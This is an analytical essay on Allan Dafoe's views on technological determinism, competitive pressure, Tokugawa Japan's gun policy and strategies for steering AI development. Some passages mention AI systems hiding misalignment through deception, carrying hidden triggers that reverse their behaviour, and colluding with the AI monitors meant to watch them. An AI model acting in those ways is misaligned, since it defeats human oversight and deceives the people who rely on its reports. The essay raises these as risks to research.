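# Allan Dafoe on technological determinism and whether to steer or stop AI

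## The interview and the debate about who controls technology

Technological determinism is a family of views that emphasize how much technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. "Hard" versions leave people little choice over the outcome, and "soft" versions leave them more. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at the AI company Google DeepMind, defended a moderate form of determinism in a 2015 paper and returned to it in a long interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit. The theory bears on a choice facing people who worry about advanced AI. They can try to steer it by influencing which kinds of AI systems companies build, in what order and with what safeguards, or they can try to stop the development of more capable systems altogether.

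80,000 Hours released *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable & how to shape AI development anyway* on 14 February 2025. Dafoe and the host, Rob Wiblin, recorded it in autumn 2024. Wiblin treats Gemini 1.5 as Google's current model, and Dafoe mentions talks among government AI safety institutes "happening in November" and the Nobel Prize announced in October 2024 for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system. Dafoe's remarks about particular models therefore describe systems two years old, but the theory does not depend on them.

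### Dafoe's career

Dafoe came to the subject as an undergraduate, wondering what shapes history and how a person might push it in a good direction. He then turned to great-power politics. Wiblin describes his thesis as a study of determinism, but IGCC, a University of California institute where he held a fellowship, lists his dissertation topic as terrorism deterrence in its profile *Allan Dafoe*. Either way, the 2015 paper is the better guide to the theory. Dafoe was a professor at Yale until 2016. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*, he worked there on the causes of peace among liberal states and on reputation and honour as motives for war. He later founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford and is now an independent non-profit. He also helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, which promotes AI systems that are better at solving cooperation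 problems.

While running GovAI, Dafoe was informally advising Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, and he concluded that he could do more from inside the company. He explained to Wiblin that, despite his determinist sympathies, he thinks a great deal depends at pivotal moments on the ideas and character of the few people present.

Dafoe gave his title as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance in a July 2024 biography in *Select Recorded Talks*. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models. His duties included tests for dangerous capabilities, risk assessment and strategy. GovAI's *Allan Dafoe* gives the same title. Google DeepMind has advertised for researchers on a "Frontier Strategy and Governance Team", so his team may have changed its name since then.

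### A force of its own, or only people deciding

Dafoe opens his 2015 paper by asking who, if anyone, controls technological change. He writes that several prominent theorists of the 1960s to the 1980s answered that technology more or less controls itself. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, described technology as autonomous. The historian Lewis Mumford described "the Machine", which people serve as cogs. The French thinker Jacques Ellul saw the driving force as *la technique*, roughly the steady takeover of life by whatever works best. On Ellul's account, people still choose, but under pressure that already determines what they choose.

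A later generation of sociologists and historians thought this far too abstract. When they studied the history of particular machines in detail, they found people with interests and ideas arguing and making decisions, and no separate force called technology driving them. The first people to build bicycles, for example, did not know what a bicycle would end up looking like. They had rival designs, some of which failed, and the design that won did not have to win. This school's view, called social constructivism, is that people's decisions, interests and ideas determine which technologies arise and what form they take.

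Dafoe began a doctorate at Cornell, in one of the school's leading departments, hoping to explain very long-run patterns in technology. The department told him that the project was a mistake and that "technological determinism" was a critic's term for a straw man that nobody serious defended. He later reviewed the literature on the term. His 2015 paper, *On Technological Determinism*, sampled the 20 references that Google Scholar ranked highest for the phrase in each of three leading journals of science and technology studies, 60 in all. It describes the phrase as mostly a critic's term, which scholars use to dismiss certain kinds of claim. The sample can show how the phrase is used within the field, but not how many scholars hold determinist views. An economic historian who held such views, for example, would mostly publish elsewhere and would be unlikely to describe them with a critic's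 term.

Some of the hostility is political. A company or government that says it has no choice about a harmful technology is excusing itself, and constructivists wanted to take that excuse away. Dotson (2015), writing in a journal of the same field, treated determinism's "antidemocratic slant" as common knowledge. Critics now make the same complaint about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Dafoe defines as a wide range of possible systems that outperform skilled humans at most tasks. They argue that when people describe AGI as bound to arrive with certain fixed properties, citizens lose the chance to imagine anything else. Dafoe answers that a naive picture of what is possible also does people a disservice, because they will direct their effort where the surrounding structure will resist them just as hard.

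Both complaints could be right, about different technologies. Talk of inevitability may help bring about something people could have refused, and a campaign against a real structural pressure may waste years. Telling these cases apart requires an account of when technology constrains people, which the constructivists had not supplied because they dismissed the question. Dafoe is fairly forgiving about this. He thinks they were trained in ethnography and asked the questions they could answer with it, and that the two camps rarely argued with each other directly.

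### What counts as determinism

The definition of technological determinism in Dafoe's paper is much milder than the straw man. It covers claims that place greater emphasis on technology's tendencies to develop autonomously and to shape society. Emphasis is a matter of degree, so a determinist in this sense can accept that people make choices. The definition also covers several largely unrelated ideas, which Dafoe went through with Wiblin.

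Dafoe thinks "technological politics" is the easiest to accept. People pursue political ends through design, as they do through voting. The long straight boulevards of Paris made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot, and he says this was in many ways the reason for building them. A constructivist can accept this, because although the boulevards constrain people, other people imposed that constraint.

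"Technological momentum" is the inertia of a system once it is established. Americans built spread-out cities around the car, and after spending that money they found it hard to return to dense, walkable centres. If momentum is strong, early choices matter enormously because a society has to live with them. Dafoe suspects that scholars overstate this. Some have argued that electric cars, or wind and solar power, could have succeeded much earlier with more investment. He guesses that costs and benefits would usually have led societies to the path they took anyway, which makes him more of a determinist on this point than the people who stress momentum.

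Winner also wrote of a "sea of unintended consequences", on which societies drift from one invention to the next, with neither a deep structure nor human choice determining where they end up. Farming, which Dafoe brings up elsewhere in the interview, is probably the biggest example. The evidence suggests that the median person's health and welfare fell during the long period between the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and presumably nobody who took up farming intended this.

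Dafoe also cites long-run trends, which first drew him to the subject. His favourite is Moore's law, the exponential growth in the number of transistors that fit on a chip, which has been so steady that people could predict it years ahead. He sees the scaling laws of AI as a successor, because they let developers forecast how far a model's prediction error will fall as they add computing power and data. He gives the further example of Germany and Japan, whose economies, by his account, returned to their pre-war paths within a decade of their devastation in the Second World War.

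Dafoe prefers to explain these curves with general equilibrium, an idea from economics. When somebody pushes on a system, the rest of it adjusts, and the adjustment may cancel, weaken or amplify the push. If history were instead just the sum of what people try to do, human will would have to explain all these curves, including the ones that made people worse off. Dafoe's explanation seems right, but Moore's law is a less clear example than it looks. Chipmakers knew about the trend and planned their research to keep up with it, so a constructivist can read the straight line as a target that people set and then met.

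Dafoe has a better argument about timing. Researchers had the basic insights about training neural networks long before those insights had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once it became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody would soon have made the breakthrough even if the actual pioneers had not. Dafoe speaks of a "seeming inevitability" about this window, since the breakthrough could not have come much earlier and was unlikely to come much later. But his argument takes the falling price of computing as given, and it addresses only when a discovery arrives, not what people then do with it.

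### Choices up close, patterns from a distance

Dafoe noticed that scholars' methods largely predict their conclusions. Those who study technology through interviews and records of particular decisions tend to conclude that individuals and ideas matter, while those who study centuries and whole economies tend towards determinism. He considers this a robust finding about the literature.

Some constructivists had an explanation ready: scholars who stand that far from the data can get away with treating technology as an agent. Dafoe thinks this unfair. On his view different things become visible at different scales, much as a temperature is a real property of a gas although no single molecule has one, and both groups can be reporting accurately. A historian who sat in on the meetings of one chip company would see engineers disagreeing and managers choosing between them. Someone who plotted transistor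 density over several decades would see a line. (There is a duller possibility that he does not discuss, which is that people with determinist leanings pick large-scale methods to begin with.)

He draws a comparison with an imaginary science of waves. Some of its researchers can show how wind ripples the surface, and others throw rocks into the water and study what happens. Then an eccentric who has travelled all over the world reports that the water is always highest when the moon is overhead and lowest when the moon is at the horizon. The others would be wrong to reject this finding just because the eccentric can't explain how the moon could pull on water. People knew that tides followed the moon long before Newton's theory of gravity explained why.

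The comparison with tides defends large-scale patterns against the objection that nobody has found the mechanism behind them. It helps less in deciding which patterns are real. Tides recur every day and are unaffected by what people believe about them, but the history of technology has happened only once, and people who learn of a trend can respond to it, as the chipmakers did. Dafoe accepts that a pattern still needs a mechanism to explain it. He proposes military and economic competition, which he thinks pushes societies to adopt whatever gives them an advantage.

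The scale argument also makes sense of his career. Someone can believe that long-run trends are hard to change and still think that who makes the decisions in a particular crisis greatly affects what happens next.

### What Dafoe says about stopping AI

The word "unstoppable" comes from the episode's title, and Dafoe does not use it in the conversation. He says that competition forces societies to adopt what technology makes possible, that the timing of some breakthroughs looks close to inevitable, and that AGI is probable, but he does not argue in the conversation that a pause in AI development is impossible. He also says that people who want to shape history should put their energy where it will have "lasting impact".

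These remarks could support an argument against a pause, but only with the further premise that the leading companies and states could not agree to ease the competitive pressure on one another. Dafoe does not claim this. Later in the interview, he says that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could deploy AI only as far as was safe. He does not say how likely such coordination is.

Others have framed the same conversation differently. The Cognitive Revolution podcast republished it with a question as its title, *Agency over AI?*, and Dafoe recommends it on his website as an interview on "Technological Determinism, Cooperative AI, and Frontier Safety". In its episode description, 80,000 Hours does apply the theory to the AI race, where even worried companies and countries feel compelled to continue for fear that less careful rivals will get there anyway. But it also acknowledges that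 the determinism "isn't absolute".

Wiblin mentioned the campaign group Pause AI only once, near the end. He told Dafoe that its supporters object to AI companies exposing the whole world to a possible catastrophe without asking it. Dafoe talked about democratic legitimacy in reply and didn't say whether he thought a pause could work. This is little evidence of his view either way, because he was answering as an employee of Google DeepMind by then. Wiblin had said earlier that Dafoe was discussing determinism in a personal capacity.

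## Dafoe's case that competition forces technology on societies

Dafoe agrees with opponents of determinism that a new technology only gives people an option, but he told 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition pushes them to take it. Once one group uses a technology that gives it an advantage, its neighbours eventually have to adopt it too, or they lose resources to that group. In the 2015 paper he named this theory military-economic adaptationism.

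### Three conditions

The theory applies only if competition between societies is intense and lasts a long time, technology makes new arrangements possible, and some of these arrangements do better in the competition than others. An arrangement is a whole package of machines, institutions and habits. In the interview, Dafoe calls these packages "ways of living".

If all this holds, the better competitors spread because they conquer the rest, outgrow them or are copied by them. Societies come to fit the competition they live under, much as animals adapt to their surroundings. If competition keeps favouring the same change, such as faster transport or greater energy use, that change continues and historians see a trend.

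This would explain how farming could spread despite its cost to people's health: a farming society could displace its neighbours by feeding more soldiers.

When competition is weak, the theory predicts much less. Local ideas and politics can then determine which technologies people use, as the constructivists said. Dafoe therefore treats his theory and theirs as special cases of a broader one, "sociotechnical selectionism", in which arrangements vary and something selects among them. He describes this selection as happening at several levels. Two people deciding what to build are guided mostly by their own ideas. If they want their invention used everywhere, they need money, which exposes them to economic competition, and at some point their whole society may have to withstand a hostile neighbour. In his thesis he made the natural environment the highest level, since a society can beat its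 rivals and still fail to sustain itself.

Wars are rare, though, and most people who adopt a technology aren't thinking about invasion. Dafoe's answer is vicarious selection, which means adapting in advance to a competitive pressure one foresees. He takes the term from a historian of aviation. Aircraft designers built wind tunnels, which imitate the conditions a wing will meet in flight, so they could reject bad wings without building whole planes and watching them crash. In the same way, a government can study a neighbour's new artillery and reform its own army without first losing a war.

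This answer makes the theory harder to test. Dafoe concedes that once people internalise a threat, one can "equally say" that an ideology of capitalism or military greatness is driving them. Both explanations predict the same reform. Air also behaves much the same inside a wind tunnel as outside it, but a government's picture of its rivals can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles, when in fact the United States did. People can therefore adopt a technology in response to competitive pressure that they have partly imagined, and this is probably the theory's weakest point.

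### How long a refusal can last

Dafoe says the pressure arrives "eventually", which could mean a decade or several centuries. The delay depends on how much faster the technology makes its adopters grow, as a made-up example, not one of his, shows. Suppose two economies start at the same size. One refuses a technology and grows by 2 percent a year, and the other adopts it and grows by 3 percent. Each year the adopter's size relative to the refuser's rises by a factor of 1.03/1.02, so the adopter is twice as large after ln 2 / ln(1.03/1.02) years, or about 71. If the technology lets the adopter grow by 12 percent a year instead, it is twice as large after about 7.4 years.

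Geography also affects how long a refusal can last. Suppose a sea protects the refuser until its rival is four times its size. The refusal can then last about 142 years against the adopter growing at 3 percent, but only about 15 years against the one growing at 12 percent. Distance, allies or a nuclear arsenal can also prolong a refusal, but by much less when the adopter grows much faster.

The example assumes that economic size turns into military or commercial power, and that the society that refuses the technology never changes its mind. A society that can copy the technology quickly may safely wait until the danger is close, but one that needs decades to train engineers and build factories has to decide much earlier.

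### Japan under the Tokugawa

Dafoe looked for a society that had chosen against what competition rewarded, to see how the choice turned out. He found Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867. In his telling, Japan had guns at first and "sort of uninvented" them. The shogunate gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had forgotten how to make them. The samurai order then lasted more than two centuries.

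In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan with steamships to demand trade. He demonstrated his cannon and handed over white flags, so that the Japanese could signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He promised to come back in a year with more ships. About 15 years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when a new government ruling in the emperor's name set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

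The claim about forgetting is wrong. It resembles the argument of a popular 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, who held that the Japanese stopped using guns for over 200 years after 1637. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) reports that Japanese historians have dismissed Perrin's argument as unsupported by the archives, and that historians abroad, such as David Howell, have also refuted it. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer, and in many places they had more than the warriors did. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants owned more than 1,000 guns and warriors owned 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number rose to 586 by 1836.

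As Dafoe says, the shogunate restricted gunmaking and paid gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they produced anything. This policy slowed innovation but did not remove guns. The Japanese knew of the flintlock, a newer firing mechanism, by 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721. But flintlocks remained gifts and objects of study, and people kept using the older matchlock.

Japan is therefore not a precedent for a society forgetting a weapon, but much of Dafoe's argument still holds. Japan's civil wars had ended by 1615, apart from a large uprising in 1637 and 1638, and after its failed invasions of Korea in the 1590s it fought no foreign war until the nineteenth century. The shogunate faced little military competition, so it could let its weapons fall behind at little risk, as Dafoe's theory predicts.

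Competition does less to explain how people used the guns they had. Enomoto describes an informal understanding between lords and villagers not to fire on each other. Villagers took guns to their protests and used them for signalling. This restraint came partly from fear of punishment and partly from the lords' need for villagers to accept their rule.

Japan's history before the Tokugawa peace also suggests that guns themselves had a limited effect. In *Guns and Government*, Morillo (1995) treated sixteenth-century Japan and Europe as a kind of natural experiment, since both acquired gunpowder weapons and went through similar changes in warfare. The Japanese case suggests that stronger government, more than guns, was the main cause of those changes. Dafoe can accept this more easily than a determinist who thinks that guns transform societies on their own, because competition could have favoured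 strong governments as well as good weapons.

#### Adapting before Perry

Dafoe considers Japan an unusually clean example of force changing a society. Elsewhere, he says, people adapt to a threat before it arrives or imitate powerful foreigners they admire, which makes the effect of force hard to isolate. In Japan's case, he finds it "very clear" that steamships and cannon forced the change.

Some Japanese had begun adapting years earlier. The Saga domain guarded Nagasaki harbour, which a British frigate had entered in 1808 disguised as a Dutch merchant ship. Britain then defeated China in the Opium War of 1840 to 1842. According to Saga Museum's *Guarding Nagasaki Harbor and the Sign of Saga Domain’s Modernization*, these events led the domain to build Japan's first reverberatory furnace, used for casting metal cannon, in 1850, three years before Perry arrived. Saga is a very good example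 of vicarious selection because it learned from China's defeat without suffering one itself.

Others tried to adapt but met political opposition. Takashima Shūhan, an official in Nagasaki, bought guns from the Dutch, worked out how to make them and founded a school of gunnery in 1834. The shogunate let him demonstrate Western methods near Edo, now Tokyo, in 1841. The next year it imprisoned him for advocating Western technology, according to *Takashima-Style Cannon*, published by Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT). He was held until 1853, when Perry's ships had convinced the government that he had been right about the gap with Western technology.

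The evidence supports Dafoe's mechanism but makes his case less tidy. In the decades when the foreign threat was already visible, Saga built a furnace while the shogunate imprisoned its best-known gunnery expert. Who held power in Japan affected how well the country had prepared by 1853, though probably not whether it would eventually have to respond. The date when it had to respond depended on another political decision, the American government's choice to send Perry.

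After his visit the shogunate quickly planned gun batteries for Edo Bay and ordered cannon from Saga, which built a second furnace and set out to make 50 of them, according to Saga Museum's *Arrival of the Black Ships and the Modernization of Saga Domain*. But the shogunate was too weak to rearm the country by itself, so it had to let the domains rearm too. Military competition had returned inside Japan as well as outside, and some of the domains went on to overthrow the shogunate.

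### Britain's local power stations

Dafoe takes his other main example from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical power. Britain long relied on a patchwork of local power stations, which Hughes thought suited a political culture that valued local control. The patchwork became too expensive in wartime, so Britain moved towards a national grid. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that this happened at the time of the Second World War, but in his paper he dates it to the First. The earlier date fits better, because in 1926 Parliament created the board that built the grid.

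Nobody in Britain had refused electricity, so this is a milder case than Japan. Competition affected how the country organised its supply, and a preference for local control lasted until it cost too much. The 1926 law also followed eight years of peacetime politics after the end of the war, which constructivists can still study.

The patchwork had not crippled Britain militarily either. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe 2023), a study of how electricity changed warfare in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, describes Britain as a leader in military electrification. A society can evidently keep an inefficient arrangement for a long time if it is strong in other ways.

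Both of Dafoe's cases end with the society giving in. Because he chose them to illustrate the mechanism, they can show how it works but not how often it prevails. A better test would start with societies that turned down a useful technology despite strong competition, and count how many held out.

### Where the theory is weaker

Dafoe acknowledges several limits to his argument. He told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, and that a more global culture also changes what gets selected. Wiblin gave the example of Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours and presumably does not set its housing policy for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe replied that the pressure is weaker but still there, since a claim that the country is losing its strategic position to an adversary can still influence domestic politics. But such a claim can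 influence politics whether or not it is accurate, and vicarious selection raised the same difficulty.

In the 2015 paper Dafoe also ranks kinds of competition by how deterministic they are, with economic competition under good regulation the least. This makes sense because a company that loses customers can shrink, merge or change its business, while a conquered state may disappear. Regulators can also change which practices succeed. If every factory must filter its smoke, owners who would have done so anyway no longer lose business to those who wouldn't.

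Dafoe also warns that theories of this kind invite just-so stories, in which someone looks at whatever survived and invents a reason why it had to. One can easily claim that a technology spread because it was advantageous, then cite its spread as proof of the advantage. Avoiding this circularity requires measuring the advantage separately, for instance by comparing costs or battlefield results from before most societies had chosen. Many loose claims about one technology's triumph over another would fail this test, but Dafoe's remark that steam power and cannon forced Japan to act passes it, because the Opium War had already shown what British forces could do.

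### Competition over AI

The condition about new arrangements is the easiest to grant for AI. The other two need more care because companies and states compete in different ways and over different timescales.

Some companies have loosened their own rules, citing competition from rivals. In 2018 Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped those exclusions in February 2025, citing a global competition for AI leadership that it said democracies should win. Two months later, OpenAI revised its safety policy so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. This is close to vicarious selection, because OpenAI wrote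 down its response to a rival's move that had not yet happened.

These cases fit Dafoe's theory but don't prove it. A company that wants defence contracts has a strong incentive to describe its choice as a necessity, which is the excuse the constructivists set out to discredit. Google's explanation has some outside evidence to support it, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to American defence or intelligence work by the end of 2024, so Google was following its competitors. It is less clear whether Google would have lost anything important by staying out, given the size of its other businesses.

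The competitive pressure on states to adopt AI depends on how large an advantage it gives and how soon. Ding and Dafoe compare AI with electricity, as a "general-purpose technology" that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and depends on changes in other technologies. They argue that such technologies strengthen armies slowly, through many separate applications and a more productive civilian economy. The gains from electricity took decades to spread through the armed services.

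Ding and Dafoe also dispute the common view that laggards catch up quickly because civilian technology is easy to obtain. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to let it exploit electricity fully across its armed forces. It kept pace with Britain in submarines, a narrower technology, which suggests that its weak electrical industry held it back more than any general military backwardness.

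If AI follows the same course as electricity, the slow payoff would weaken the case for haste, because a state that held back for a year or two would be unlikely to face sudden defeat. But that state might fall behind in skills and infrastructure that take a long time to build, and be unable to catch up when it needed to. The analogy could also fail, because AI systems can contribute to AI research, whereas electricity did not by itself help to design better generators. The gains from AI could therefore arrive much faster.

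#### How fast followers catch up

The pressure also depends on how quickly capabilities spread to companies and states behind the leaders. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. By his figures, the cost of training a model of a given ability falls roughly tenfold every two years, so a $100 million model would cost $10 million after two years and $1 million after four. Many more groups can then afford it, including careless or malicious ones.

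Dafoe found some comfort in the delay. "Two years is a long time", he said, because a two-year-old model is far inferior to the best ones. Responsible developers could use the best models to defend against people misusing weaker ones, which he called "the win condition". But his two years is the time it takes for training to become ten times cheaper, and followers with large budgets do not have to wait for that. The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, now trail the leading models by months, so defenders have a much shorter head start than Dafoe's example implies.

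A short lag also makes restraint riskier for the leader, since a company that pauses for half a year may find that others have caught up. It also makes racing less rewarding, because a lead that lasts only months is worth less. A state whose army has downloaded a capable model still has to find the engineers, computing power and uses for it. Similarly, Ding and Dafoe would not count an army as having adopted electricity because it had bought a single dynamo.

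## Dafoe's case for steering AI, and the view that steering is futile

A head start of a few months helps defenders only if they have protection ready. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the whole field of AGI safety rests on this idea, but he thinks it is hard to put into practice.

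The protection can be a safety device that goes with the dangerous technology. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which needs no engine and could have come before the car instead of decades after it. It can also be a countermeasure, such as a vaccine developed before a disease spreads. Or it can be a substitute that does the same job with less harm. If solar power had become cheaper than fossil fuel early on, investors might have built an economy around it. Substitutes can also differ in their political effects. Dafoe mentions Winner's argument that nuclear power favours authoritarian government because it needs central control and heavy security, while small communities can run their own wind and solar power.

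Dafoe has two doubts about steering technology this way. First, people must find two technologies that would both work, before one has already won in the market. Knowing even one viable next step is enough to start a good business, so people should expect to find two only rarely. Second, they must foresee where each path leads, including the later inventions that each makes possible. The seatbelt is an easy case because the harm was so simple. When a fast vehicle stops suddenly, the people inside keep moving.

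Wiblin thought these doubts mostly don't apply to AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what their operators intend. He argued that nobody is trying to sell misaligned AI, so the only choice is how much effort to add to something almost everyone wants. Dafoe agreed that alignment is a very good bet overall, but said that if almost everyone wants it, much of the work would happen anyway.

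### What the market would supply anyway

AI companies have a strong commercial reason to work on alignment, because an assistant that ignores instructions or insults its users is a bad product. Dafoe's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers worried about AGI developed RLHF, and it became one of the main methods behind commercial chatbots. Dafoe guesses that without those researchers it might have come two years later, once the market demanded it, but he offers no evidence for the figure.

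Getting a safeguard two years earlier may prevent great harm or none, depending on when the danger arrives. Suppose the danger is a single catastrophe, and early effort moves a safeguard from 2031 to 2029 (the dates are invented). The effort helps only if the catastrophe comes between those dates. In 2027 the safeguard would be too late even with the effort, and by 2034 it would be ready without it. Someone who thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the effort helps should value it at 15 percent of the harm it would prevent, which is still a great deal if the catastrophe is large enough. Timing matters less when the harm is continuing. Cars injured people every year, so getting seatbelts two years earlier would have saved lives even though the danger had arrived long before.

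Early work on a safeguard can also bring the danger closer. Suppose the safeguard would have come in 2031 and the danger in 2032. If early work moves the safeguard to 2029 but the danger to 2028, the danger now comes first. Wiblin raised the jibe that safety researchers had sped up what they feared by developing RLHF, which made language models far more useful. He answered that any workable AGI would need some such method sooner or later.

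Dafoe concludes that people should look for safety work that the market would not do in time. He suggests work on deception, where a misaligned system hides its misalignment. Deception might become a serious problem only around the time AI becomes very powerful, so today's products give companies little reason to solve it. Another reason, which Dafoe does not give, is that customers can't punish a company for deception they don't notice.

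### Dafoe's bet on cooperative skill

Dafoe's own choice is cooperative skill, the ability to reach and keep mutually beneficial agreements. He and several co-authors made the case for it in a 2020 paper. Cooperative skill is different from being kind or obliging. Someone who sends an AI system to negotiate a contract wants it to find a deal that suits both sides, if one exists, but not to give things away.

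Dafoe argues that alignment is not enough for a good outcome. Suppose every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted, but the great powers remained rivals. Each would have powerful systems serving its side of the conflict, and Cold War brinkmanship shows how much danger governments will accept for an advantage. Now suppose developers had solved only 90 percent of alignment but knew how far they could trust their systems. If humanity could coordinate globally, it would use AI only within those limits.

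From this Dafoe concludes that global coordination is "almost a necessary and sufficient condition" for things to go well. Coordination is sufficient only if people know the limits of their systems. If the systems can deceive them, a perfectly coordinated world could make the same mistake everywhere at once. Calling coordination necessary is also too strong, because the Cold War ended without a nuclear war and without the kind of global coordination he describes. His examples support the weaker conclusion that rivalry could ruin the benefits of well-aligned AI.

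AI might help people reach and keep agreements. Negotiators often hold back information because the other side could use it against them. Dafoe suggests that each party could send an AI delegate into a sealed environment that releases only a proposed deal or the news that there is none, so the delegates could speak frankly. Even when two sides know which deal they want, each may fear that the other will break it. Dafoe credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the most compelling answer, in which rival AI systems jointly build a third, check that it favours neither of them, and let it enforce the deal. Nobody has shown that such a check is possible. Google DeepMind researchers have built a more modest tool, the "Habermas Machine", which summarises people's views on a political question and drafts a statement they can agree on. Dafoe says it did this better than the human mediators the researchers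 hired.

Wiblin pointed out that the market objection applies here too, because an agent that cannot cooperate is bad at its job. Dafoe says that Shulman and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, expect cooperative skill to come as a by-product of AGI. He accepts that some of it will, but says AI systems may find each other harder to read than people do. Humans share a biology and a fairly narrow range of goals. An AI system might have unfamiliar goals, refuse to let a rival inspect its workings, or contain a hidden trigger that reverses its behaviour. The market will probably also leave some cooperative skills underfunded, since companies will pay for an agent that gets them a good price, but no single customer has much reason to pay for preventing wars.

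#### When cooperation is the danger

Better cooperation benefits those who take part but can harm everyone else, as when students cooperate in an exam, companies fix prices or criminals form gangs. For AI, the most worrying case is collusion. Many safety plans use some AI systems to watch others, assuming that a misaligned system could not persuade the systems watching it to collude. That assumption becomes weaker as AI systems get better at cooperating. Dafoe says this is probably one of the biggest drawbacks of his programme for AGI safety, and that investigating it should come first. He still favours the programme because he thinks so much depends on global coordination.

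Others would prefer AI that is brilliant at materials science but socially naive. It could deliver new medicines and materials, and people could manage it more easily because it would not outwit them. Dafoe attributes this preference to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though he says he cannot speak for them. He replies that rapid technical progress would bring disruption faster than societies could adapt, so societies need better ways of reaching agreement first.

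The disagreement is mostly about which danger is greater. People who mainly fear that AI systems will manipulate their operators have good reason to keep them socially unskilled, but those more worried about war between states with obedient AI have good reason to make them socially skilled. Some designs might satisfy both groups. The Habermas Machine, for example, drafts statements for people to accept or reject and does not need to negotiate with other machines. Dafoe describes cooperative AI as a portfolio, and this part of it seems much safer than training agents to make deals with each other.

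### Where governance researchers can help

Tests of a single model cannot reveal every danger. In 2019 Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot introduced the term structural risk for harm that arises from the situation in which people use a technology, such as rivalry between states, rather than from a defect or a malicious user alone. In the Cuban Missile Crisis the weapons had no relevant fault and legitimate leaders controlled them, but the leaders' rivalry led them to risk nuclear war. Railways are a less obvious example. Some historians argue that they gave a great advantage to whichever army mobilised first, and that their schedules made mobilisation almost impossible to reverse, dangers that inspecting the tracks would not have revealed.

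Researchers outside AI companies can therefore study how a model that passes its safety tests would change the way armies, companies and governments act toward one another. This is partly why Dafoe says the field needs more historians, economists, political scientists and ethnographers. He thinks governments must usually provide the remedies, and that several must act together when the risk crosses borders.

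He also wants more forecasting. Developers cannot use scaling laws to predict when a model will be able to carry out a cyberattack or help a biologist. Dafoe's team asked forecasters with good track records to estimate when models would reach certain scores on its tests for dangerous capabilities. People outside the companies could run similar exercises. Such forecasts estimate when the danger will arrive, but the seatbelt calculation also requires an estimate of when the market would provide the safeguard.

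Steering is easiest before a society has invested heavily in one path, so Dafoe advises people to ask at the start of a large investment whether it will close off others. This advice is in slight tension with his suspicion that scholars overstate technological momentum, but asking early takes little effort even if he is right about that. For the pivotal moments that drew him to DeepMind, he recommends advising the people who will make the decisions, or helping careful and competent people into those positions. He names Hassabis and Legg as such people, but he works for their company, so his praise is weak evidence. His own theory also implies a limit to what this advice can achieve, because even a well-informed executive faces pressure from competitors.

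### The case that the order is already fixed

Dafoe thinks "it matters what kind of AGI we build". Harder determinists think people have almost no say in this. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses. They published the essay through Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not keep it from the valley floor.

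Their evidence starts with simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, makes a similar case in *Progression of the Inevitable*, citing a history that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. Barnett and colleagues add that societies with no contact developed in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigated farming, tax officials and a hereditary nobility, although their society and his had developed separately for more than 10,000 years.

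They also answer the obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that the United States could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to prevent it. Nobody has cloned humans, but they say cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. So they are claiming that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, as they think AI does.

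These two kinds of evidence differ in strength. Hall and Héroult worked from the same chemistry in connected economies, so their case shows that an invention tends to arrive soon after its ingredients become available. Dafoe says the same about neural networks and cheap computing. Kelly admits that a proof would need history to be run more than once, and the Aztecs come closer to that. But the separate histories match only in outline, and their dates differ by thousands of years.

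Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, disputes even the outline. In *Technocalvinism*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute, he points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago replies that handcarts need none and that the Incas, who had llamas, loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He also complains that determinism cannot be disproved, because if a society declines a technology, a determinist can say that the advantage was not decisive or that not enough time has passed. Dafoe's own warning about just-so stories applies to such explanations.

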